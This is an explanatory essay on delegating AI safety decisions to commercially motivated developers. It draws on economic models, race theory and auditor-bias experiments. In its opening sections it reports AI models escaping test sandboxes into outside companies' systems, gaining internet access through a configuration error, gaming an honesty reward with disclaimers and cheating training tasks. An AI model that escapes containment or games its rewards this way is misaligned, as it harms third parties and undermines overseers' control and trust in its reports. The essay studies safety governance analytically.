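# Leaving safety-critical design choices to AI developers with mixed commercial motives

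## The decisions at issue and who can make them

A company that builds an advanced AI model also makes most of the decisions about its safety. It chooses when to cut the model off from the internet, how to train it towards human values and when it is fit for use. It also earns more if the model is ready sooner. Economists use the word delegation for leaving a decision to a better-informed party whose aims differ from those of the public the decision affects. Governments have so far delegated most safety decisions about AI to the developers, although a few laws now impose duties on them.

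OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026. After internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra, a model in training, had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Meanwhile, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI could have carried on as planned, but it isolated Astra further, added training meant to make it behave better, and slowed down. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold.

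In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI resumed training and internal use in October, after barring internet access during the training of its frontier (most advanced) models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI made these decisions itself. It told the White House about the Astra delay, but a White House official described that to Axios as voluntary.

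### Containment and value learning

Astra's developers had two kinds of safeguard to choose from. One is containment, which limits what an AI system can reach or do through isolated test environments, network limits, access permissions and monitoring. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a model can break into computers can run it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with dummy targets and no route to the internet.

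A value-learning component is a part of training meant to make a system learn and act on human values or stated principles. Developers usually call it alignment training. For example, they might reward a model for admitting that it failed to finish a task, so that it is less likely to falsely claim success.

Good containment limits the damage a model can do, whatever its inclinations, while alignment training tries to change those inclinations, so neither replaces the other. Containment and monitoring can catch a dangerous action but don't address its cause, as Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after its own models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. But it is hard to tell whether alignment training has worked. While training a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a reward intended to encourage honesty, and the model learned to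 earn it by piling on disclaimers. An engineer can check fairly directly whether a sandbox has an open connection, but judging whether a model has become honest requires interpretation, which leaves more room for a developer's interests to influence the answer.

Someone still has to make even the easy check. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, an outside contractor's test environment had internet access by mistake, and Anthropic admitted it had been relying largely on that one layer of defence.

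### Four moments for adding a safeguard

A developer can add either kind of safeguard before training, during training, before its own staff use the model, or before release. The consequences of delay, and the people who notice it, differ from stage to stage.

Before training starts, the developer builds the sandboxes and the environments, which are the practice tasks a model learns from. A delay at this stage takes up staff time and postpones later work, but it doesn't waste any completed training. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system around them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could be used in another run.

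Once a training run is under way, acting on a safety concern can mean discarding work the developer has already paid for. Anthropic had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training that February after seeing signs of cheating. Closer monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Outside experts estimated that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face breach cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is a modest sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and the two-week pause in training probably hurt it more.

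Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define it by task, so it includes any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or running safety tests, even if the public can use the same model. Developers rely on these models to build the next ones, so withholding a model from staff slows the company's research. Outsiders cannot see whether a company accepts that delay or skips it. Charnock and colleagues argue that this lack of visibility leaves policymakers unable to assess the risk.

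Tests before internal use can also miss problems. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that when it gave some staff a model built for long tasks, they saw failures that its existing evaluations had not caught. The company paused access, built new tests, improved alignment training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

Delay before release is the kind of delay that customers and investors notice. The developer has spent money on the model but cannot yet sell it, while a competitor may have a better product out. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that major models appeared roughly every 110 days. On that schedule, a two-week pause takes up about an eighth of the time between releases.

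### Mixed motives

OpenAI and Anthropic are mixed-motive developers because they pursue safety and also revenue, market position or prestige, and these aims can conflict. Moving faster brings in more revenue. Investors want a return, competitors could take their customers, and employees who hold shares grow richer as the company does. Each company's founding mission, its reputation, the risk of lawsuits and its employees' beliefs counter these commercial pressures.

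Some of these motives can make a company either more or less careful. A reputation for safety can win customers, and fear of liability can make a company careful or make it reluctant to put its doubts in writing. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes both companies pausing training while they reportedly prepared trillion-dollar share offerings. Each wanted to look more attentive to safety than the other without slowing so much that it lost customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing development if needed. Founders who signed it also stand to gain from a successful share offering.

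A firm that cared only about profit would spend on safety only as long as doing so raised its profits, and governments could steer it with fines and liability alone. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. This looks like more than profit-seeking, but a firm that cared only about profit might have done the same if it feared a ruinous breach.

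One can also argue that developers will eventually have to put profit first. Frontier training is so expensive that only backers who expect a return will pay for it, and a developer that disappointed them would lose its place to one that didn't. On this view, a developer can keep to its mission only while doing so costs little. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against this, but a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a year's delay for safety.

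A developer acting in bad faith knows that a system is unsafe and hides the fact. Mixed motives require no lie, because they can influence honest judgements about whether an alarm is false or whether another week of testing would change anything. An error that serves the company's interest looks like any other error, often even to the person making it. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had in some cases dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use too long. The company's account doesn't link those dismissals to commercial pressure, and reviewers having too many warnings to get through would explain them equally well.

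### Who writes the threshold and who reads the test

Developers' main answer to this problem is the safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. In the basic form, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, a certain protection must be in place, and the developer waits until it is ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists a timetable for tests and conditions for halting development among the features these frameworks share.

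OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also from OpenAI, explains that "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, so a test result could slow Astra's development as well as its launch.

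Applying the thresholds takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for the automation of AI research. The company will treat it as crossed if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if it sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Outsiders would struggle to make either estimate without the company's data.

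The developer normally sets the safety threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must explicitly approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. Anthropic concedes in the same policy that work on safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

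Under these arrangements, developers do not always reach the conclusion that suits them commercially. OpenAI interpreted its own tests of Astra in a way that delayed its own product. It had erred in the other direction with the model that got into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. An outsider might have underestimated it too, but only OpenAI's estimate determined whether the model was monitored.

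### Three arrangements

An internal safety team is a group of the developer's own staff who test systems, advise on safeguards and may have the power to delay or stop work. External review is assessment by people from outside the company, sometimes by embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with almost as much access as an employee. A regulatory trigger is a condition in law, such as an amount of computing power, a level of revenue or an incident, that creates a legal duty when it is met. Companies are usually subject to some combination of the three.

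| | Internal safety team | External review | Regulatory trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the information? | The developer | The developer, which shows reviewers part of it; embedded evaluators see much more | The developer, which must report certain facts |
| Who decides? | Executives, on the team's advice | Executives, who may have to answer published criticism | Lawmakers set the condition and the duty; executives usually choose how to comply |
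| Who can stop the work? | Executives, and the team where they have given it that power | Executives; reviewers only if a contract or law empowers them | A regulator or court, where the law provides for it |
| Who bears the cost of error? | The developer in part, the public for the rest | The same, plus some damage to the reviewer's name | The same, with penalties moving some of the cost to the developer |

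Who bears the losses from an error changes least from one arrangement to the next. A company can lose at most what it is worth, and a bad enough accident would cost other people more than that.

Employees well below the executive level can have the power to stop work. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI adopted in August 2026, a top-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Executives still decide whether to begin a large run or release a model, and the team that advises them works for them. Using internal auditors, who report directly to a board, would be one way to reduce this dependence on executives. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks of AI developers covered compliance with safety frameworks, and they noted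 that external checks mostly did not cover internal use.

External reviewers are more independent, but they depend on the developer for access and are sometimes brought in late. Anthropic's reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements. Anthropic describes the dangers its models pose in risk reports. It requires a full outside review of a report only when a covered model has crossed the research-automation threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, though the Trust can ask for a review at other times. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, which is normally after the chief executive has approved it. A critical review can therefore come out after the decision it criticises, although Anthropic hopes to move reviews earlier.

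A regulatory trigger can work without the developer's opinion of its own model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, uses computing power thresholds set in law, whereas the company's Preparedness Framework relies on OpenAI's assessment of what a model can do. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but it is only a rough guide to danger, so a trigger based on it will catch some harmless models and miss some harmful ones.

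### Deciding well and having the right to decide

How far to leave these decisions to developers depends on two questions. The first is whether developers add the right safeguards at the right moment, given what they could have known. The second is whether the decision is theirs to make, since a developer could interpret every test result correctly and still impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. A legislature has a better claim to decide for those people, but it may know too little to decide well or take too long.

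Developers have conceded that outsiders should have some role in these decisions. Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone may let the least careful developers set the pace, and that third parties should ideally judge whether each developer's safety case is good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government interventions that "shift incentives". Such requests commit a company to little until a law passes, and the company may hope to help write that law. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

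Evidence can do much to show whether developers decide well, but less to settle who has the right to decide. It helps with the second question mainly by showing who gets hurt and who had a say. The evidence from outside AI consists of economic models of biased decision-makers, experiments on conflicts of interest, accident investigations in aviation and nuclear power, and statistical studies of industries that judge their own safety. The evidence on AI developers themselves is newer and thinner, and consists of records of their incidents and decisions, scores for how well they have kept their commitments, the findings of outside reviewers, and the first laws to put conditions on their choices.

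## Economic models of delegating safety decisions

In economic models of delegation, a principal, who bears the consequences of a decision, chooses whether to let an agent make it. In AI safety, the principal is the public, or a legislature acting for it, and the agent is the developer. The developer is much better informed than the legislature but, unlike the legislature, is biased by commercial motives.

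Bengt Holmstrom first analysed the problem in the 1970s, using a model in which the principal sets a range of permitted decisions and the agent chooses within it. He found that the range should be wider when the agent knows more or when the two sides want nearly the same thing.

The principal could instead ask the agent for advice and then decide. But an agent who wants less protection will slant its advice, the principal will discount it, and some of the agent's information will be lost. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that the principal does better to delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. A legislature that knows very little may therefore do better to let a biased developer decide than to ask for the developer's advice and decide itself.

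The right to decide also gives little control to someone who doesn't know what to choose. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss who has learned nothing about the possible projects approves whatever her subordinate proposes, because she might pick something worse herself. A regulator that had to approve every AI model but couldn't test them would be in the same position. Subordinates also gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or a decision is urgent.

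Giving up the right to decide can also make a subordinate work harder. Suppose a boss's favourite project is worth 100 to her and her subordinate's favourite is worth 60 to her. She has a 20% chance of finding out which project is which, and he has a 50% chance. If she keeps the right to decide, she can expect 0.2 × 100 plus 0.8 × 0.5 × 60, which is 44. If she gives it up, he has more reason to investigate because he knows she can't overrule him. If his chance rises to 90%, she can expect 0.9 × 60 plus 0.1 × 0.2 × 100, which is 56. By the same logic, a developer that expected a regulator to overrule it might investigate its models less thoroughly. The argument is weaker for tests the developer needs to run anyway to build its product.

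### A worked example

Suppose a model needs a level of safeguard t, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the developer knows t. Society loses (a − t)² if the actual level is a, so a large mismatch does much more harm than a small one. The developer prefers t − b, where b is its bias, because safeguards slow it down. Zero represents ordinary industry practice, so a developer can go below it.

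Under full delegation, the developer always chooses t − b. The mismatch is always b, and society's expected loss is b².

A law could instead fix one level for every model. The best fixed level is the midpoint, a = 1/2, and its expected loss is the average of (1/2 − t)² over t, which is 1/12. Full delegation is better than this rule when b² is below 1/12, or b is below about 0.289.

Society could also set a floor and let the developer choose any level above it. The best floor is b. The developer wants t − b, so it goes above the floor only if t is more than 2b. For lower values of t, it stays at the floor, which equals the average need in those cases. These cases contribute 2b³/3 to the expected loss. In the remaining cases, a share of 1 − 2b, the developer falls short by b, which contributes b²(1 − 2b). The total expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³, for b up to 1/2.

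| Arrangement | Expected loss | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | b² | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Fixed rule at 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Delegation above a floor at b | b² − (4/3)b³ | 0.029 | 0.075 |

The floor does best at both values of b. When b is 0.4, though, the developer goes above it in only a fifth of cases, and the floor does not do much better than the fixed rule. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows more generally that an unbroken range of permitted decisions is the best policy when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

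The example treats too much caution as being as bad as too little, which is hard to believe of a system that could cause a catastrophe. If a shortfall is instead nine times as bad as an excess of the same size, and b is 0.2, full delegation produces a loss of 0.36. The best fixed rule rises from 0.5 to 0.75, with a loss of about 0.19, and the best floor rises from 0.2 to 0.6, with a loss of about 0.17. Some discretion is still worth allowing, but much less of it, and full delegation, which was clearly better than the fixed rule, now produces nearly twice the loss. Even these figures assume that losses grow smoothly, whereas the loss from a containment failure might be almost zero until the safeguards fall slightly short, and then very large.

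The example also assumes that society knows b. Under the original, symmetric loss function, if a legislature thinks b is 0.1 and sets the floor at 0.1, but b is really 0.4, the loss is about 0.102, which is worse than under the fixed rule. The opposite mistake, a floor of 0.4 when b is really 0.1, gives a loss of about 0.027. A legislature that is unsure of b should probably err towards a high floor.

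The principal might offer different terms to developers with different biases. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that setting the same limit for every developer is best if the principal's losses grow steeply enough as decisions get worse.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends leaving a developer free up to a hard quota. Their *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) recommends a similar limit for dangers that become clearer over time. It considers an AI firm that learns about its technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and that can't undo what it has already scaled up. The firm cares less than society about harms or gains more from success. A cap on how much the firm can scale up in each period gives the best worst-case result, whatever the firm learns privately and however strong its bias. If the firm chooses to go slower than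 the cap, it does so for reasons society would share, so the regulator only has to stop it from going too fast. The regulator still needs some expertise, because it sets the cap from what it knows itself.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A government could make developers pay for any damage they cause instead of choosing safeguards itself. If a developer expected to pay in full, its interests would match society's and b would shrink towards zero. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains what goes wrong when a party is "judgment proof", meaning it doesn't have enough money to cover what it legally owes.

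Suppose a firm worth $500 billion has a model that could cause $5 trillion of harm, and a $10 billion safeguard would cut the probability of that harm by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth 1% of $5 trillion to society, or $50 billion, so the firm ought to buy it. But the firm can't lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so the safeguard saves it only $5 billion in expected liability. A firm that cared only about money would turn it down. The firm would have to be worth $1 trillion to break even on the purchase.

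*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that firms also take up dangerous activities too often when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. A law could require a firm to hold more assets before it starts, but that would shut out some smaller firms whose work is worth doing. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions. If insurers can't, it makes firms less careful, because the insurer pays for the accident. An insurer of AI developers would therefore need much the same access as an external reviewer, and probably couldn't cover a $5 trillion loss.

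A law that requires the safeguard in advance works regardless of the firm's wealth. But lawmakers have to know which safeguard to require, which brings back the problem of the uninformed principal.

### What a company rewards

Liability falls on the company, but the staff who test its models respond to what the company rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, ask why employers so often pay fixed wages when standard theory suggests paying for results. Part of their answer is that most jobs include several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. If an employer pays well for the measurable tasks, staff will take time from the rest.

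A manager at an AI company can see whether a model came out on time and how well it writes code. The manager has more trouble seeing whether a tester looked carefully for signs of deception, because finding nothing could mean that the model is honest or that the search was poor. A big bonus for meeting the release date will therefore tend to reduce careful testing, even if everyone involved cares about safety.

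Adding a bonus for safety may not fix this. The company would have to base the bonus on something it could count, such as closed network connections or passed tests. Staff would then spend more time on containment, where success is fairly easy to check, and less on finding out whether alignment training had worked. A law that rewards developers for passing an easily measured test could distort their efforts in the same way.

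Multitask theory supports giving hard-to-measure work to separate people on fixed salaries, which is a reason to have an internal safety team. Company shares partly undo the effect of a fixed salary, because a tester who owns them gains from a successful launch. An outside reviewer doesn't gain from the launch but may want the developer's next contract, and experiments with paid auditors have measured the bias this creates.

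### Racing against other developers

A developer's bias also depends on its competitors. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

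Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning without the cut, and in that case the cut only adds risk. Teams therefore choose s = µ/(en), where the gain and the loss balance, or full safety if that figure is 1 or more.

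With µ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but five teams still face a 60% probability of disaster. These figures illustrate how the incentives work and aren't estimates of any real danger.

The race becomes riskier when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with µ and e at 1, this knowledge raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. External reviewers who publish how capable a model is might therefore speed up its competitors, although a report on its safeguards would not necessarily do so.

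*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its budget between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes the outcome more dangerous. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even when each expects that reaching AGI would do it more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe that a rival caused, so it may as well try to win. When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can reduce the danger, so limits on computing power don't always help.

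*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. If a developer expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway, it faces the same catastrophe whether it deploys or waits. The catastrophe therefore cancels out of the comparison, and only the prize for coming first affects the choice. This holds only if the danger is the same either way. If waiting allowed time for safety work, or led the rival to wait too, the size of the catastrophe would matter.

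Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, although the incidents of 2026 did slow it briefly. Tan proposes making developers liable for twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player, or making the winner share its prize. Liability on that scale has Shavell's problem, since no developer could pay it. Tan accepts that nobody could collect after an existential disaster but expects the threat to deter developers beforehand. However, a firm worth $500 billion can lose only $500 billion. Sharing the prize looks more practical because the winner would have the money to share.

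Race models also help explain why developers ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where he is dean, that firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A developer can sincerely want a limit that binds everyone while refusing to slow down alone. In the worked example, b would then depend partly on how fast rivals move, so a floor that applied to every developer could make each one less biased.

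*Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025) models whether a developer with a social mission could win the race and then hold back. In the model, such a developer fails even though safe AGI is possible and some funders will accept lower profits to get it.

Gans argues in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* that a mission-driven developer has little reason to try to win the race to AGI. A for-profit firm without competitors would sell a safe version of AGI and charge more for an unrestricted one. A mission-driven developer would sell only the safe version, so it would earn less from winning and could spend less on the race. If it won anyway, the for-profit firm would probably still enter the market. Competition would then lower the price of the unrestricted version, so more people would use it. The mission-driven developer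 could limit that use only at a prohibitive cost.

Gans formalizes the argument that developers eventually have to put profit first. He treats safety as a restriction that some customers would pay to avoid. That fairly describes refusing to help with hacking, but customers would pay extra for a model that doesn't delete their files or lie about its work. Gans also ignores what a mission-driven developer might achieve by publishing safety methods or pressing for laws. He concludes that lasting safety would probably require a global project run by governments.

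### The case for leaving decisions to developers

Regulators have failings too, including knowing less than developers. In the worked example, society loses 0.083 under the best fixed rule set by a legislature that can't see t, but only 0.040 when a developer with a bias of 0.2 decides. Society therefore does better by leaving the decision to the informed developer, unless the developer is badly biased or errors in one direction do much more harm than errors in the other.

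Regulators are also slow. A law can take years, and several generations of models may appear in that time. Suppose that new models shift the range of needs from 0–1 to 0.5–1.5 while the rule stays at 1/2. The expected loss from the rule rises from 0.083 to 0.333. If a developer that can see the new needs makes the choice instead, the expected loss is still b², which is 0.160 even with a bias of 0.4.

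Regulating the wrong firms can also reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI and specialist firms adapt it for particular uses. When the regulator set a minimum safety level only for the specialists, safety fell below its unregulated level in two of the three domains studied. This could happen if the general developer did less safety work because it expected the specialists to make up the difference. Regulating only the general developer improved safety slightly in all three domains, and regulating both avoided the decline. The result is a good reason not to regulate specialists alone, but it doesn't justify exempting the companies that build frontier models.

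A regulator may also come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler set out the classic theory in 1971. Suppose that a rule would cost one company $1 billion and would be worth $5 to each of 300 million people, or $1.5 billion in total. The company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars to stop the rule, but hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending it for $5. The regulator's officials hear mostly from the company, rely on it for data, and may hope to work there later.

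A captured regulator can be worse than none, because it can reassure the public while approving what the developer already wanted, and it can write rules that keep out smaller rivals. Critics already allege such capture in AI policy. But a developer with full discretion can do what it wants without capturing a regulator, so the danger of capture is a better argument for simple rules that are hard to bend than for no rules.

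Developers also have reputations to protect. If a model leaks customers' data or damages their systems, they can leave within days, long before a court rules. This threat reduces b for harms that customers notice and can trace to the developer. It does less to prevent rare disasters, because a careless company can go years without causing one. A reputation also can't be worth more than the company that owns it, so the developer's possible loss is capped, as it is for the judgment-proof firm.

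### The right to contest a decision

All these models define a good decision as one with good results, so they don't address whether the developer has the right to make it. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, a person or institution dominates people if it can interfere in their lives without being under their control, even if it treats them well. On this view, people need a practical way to challenge, review and override decisions that affect them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies this test to AI, along with a test of legitimacy that is met if decision-makers give reasons people could reasonably accept.

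Rost rated six arrangements, ranging from sentencing software in US courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and found legitimacy and freedom from domination strained more consistently than the ability to correct a system or the resilience of institutions. These are one person's ratings of six cases, but the sentencing case illustrates the objection. Defendants can't inspect the software that contributes to their sentences or contest its inputs, and many people would find that wrong even if the software were accurate. Someone whose hospital loses power because a model escaped its sandbox has even less recourse, and may never learn that a developer had decided how to contain the model.

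But one can argue that the power to overrule decisions may hurt the people who hold it. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A developer that expects a veto may propose what it expects to be approved instead of what it thinks best. Aghion and Tirole likewise find that an agent whose aims differ enough from the principal's may share less information if the principal can overrule it. People also routinely accept expert decisions that they can't veto, such as an engineer's design for a bridge. If elected governments have left AI safety decisions to developers, they can also take those decisions back.

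Dessein's result is about outcomes, so it doesn't address the objection that people have no say. It also concerns a veto over individual decisions, and people can contest decisions in milder ways, such as demanding reasons, suing afterwards or voting for a legislature that will raise minimum safety standards. Bridge engineers, for example, already work under a licence and a building code that voters can change. Taking back delegated power works only if a mistake leaves enough time to do it, and people in other countries have no vote.

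## Field and laboratory experiments on conflicts of interest

A reviewer who wants to keep a client has a reason to judge it leniently. To measure the effect of this incentive, a researcher has to change who hires the reviewer and compare the results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that did this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

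### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Normally the plant chose and paid the auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured what came out of the plant's chimneys and drains, and reported the readings.

The scheme already had rules against cheating. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But a plant could still look for a lenient auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

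The researchers worked with the regulator to reform the system for 233 plants, chosen at random from 473, and left the other 240 under the old rules. Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

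Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boilers, but the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, including readings for some plants that were much cleaner, so the auditors were apparently making up passing numbers to save the cost of measuring.

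Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the reformed audit system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because mainly the dirtiest plants cleaned up. These plants risked the most severe penalties if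 auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants only slightly above it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. They followed it for only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

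### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every reformed plant got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, and incentive pay was added at all of them in the second year. To separate the effects, the researchers would have had to try different combinations at different plants, but they had too few plants to do that reliably.

Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when incentive pay began. This suggests that the pay mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if engineers had recently checked their work there, which suggests that re-checking also mattered.

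The parts probably also depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent readings if nobody checked them. Checks would help less if plants could keep hiring lenient auditors. Random assignment wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. A government that copied only the central fund would therefore have little reason to expect an 80% drop in false reports.

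### More inspections, chosen at random

The same economists ran a second experiment with the Gujarat regulator at the same time, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the rate at which the regulator's own staff inspected certain plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. An earlier version, Duflo and colleagues' 2014 working paper, reports that the regulator cited these plants for violations more than twice as often but was no more likely to find the extreme polluters.

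When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. It might inspect these ten times a year, while it inspected half of the plants less than once a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate, from simulations rather than a direct comparison, that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

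Choosing the reviewer at random still seems useful because it stops the client from picking a friendly one. It's less clear that reviewers should choose what to examine at random. If a law doubled the number of tests on AI models without leaving evaluators free to pursue what worried them, it might double the number of minor findings without turning up any additional serious ones.

### Experts who know which side hired them

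Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their numbers were false, but bias also affects experts who are trying to be fair. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from case files, and deceived them about who wanted the assessments.

According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training in two standard risk tests to experts who would come back and score files for $100 each. When the experts returned, a real lawyer talked to them for about 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the case was fictional.

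On one of the tests, the Psychopathy Checklist, the supposed prosecution experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence experts. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person come within two points of each other 92% of the time. Across every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairings. Ordinary error would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. The usual threshold for concern is 30 points, so a six-point gap could change how a court sees an offender.

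The gap was smaller on the other test, the more standardized Static-99. Who hires an AI reviewer therefore probably matters more when the reviewer judges a model's honesty than when the reviewer checks a sandbox.

When the researchers sent the experts their scores, most thought the problem was with other experts. Those in the public sector suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. A reviewer's sincere assurance that the client had no influence is therefore weak evidence that the review was independent.

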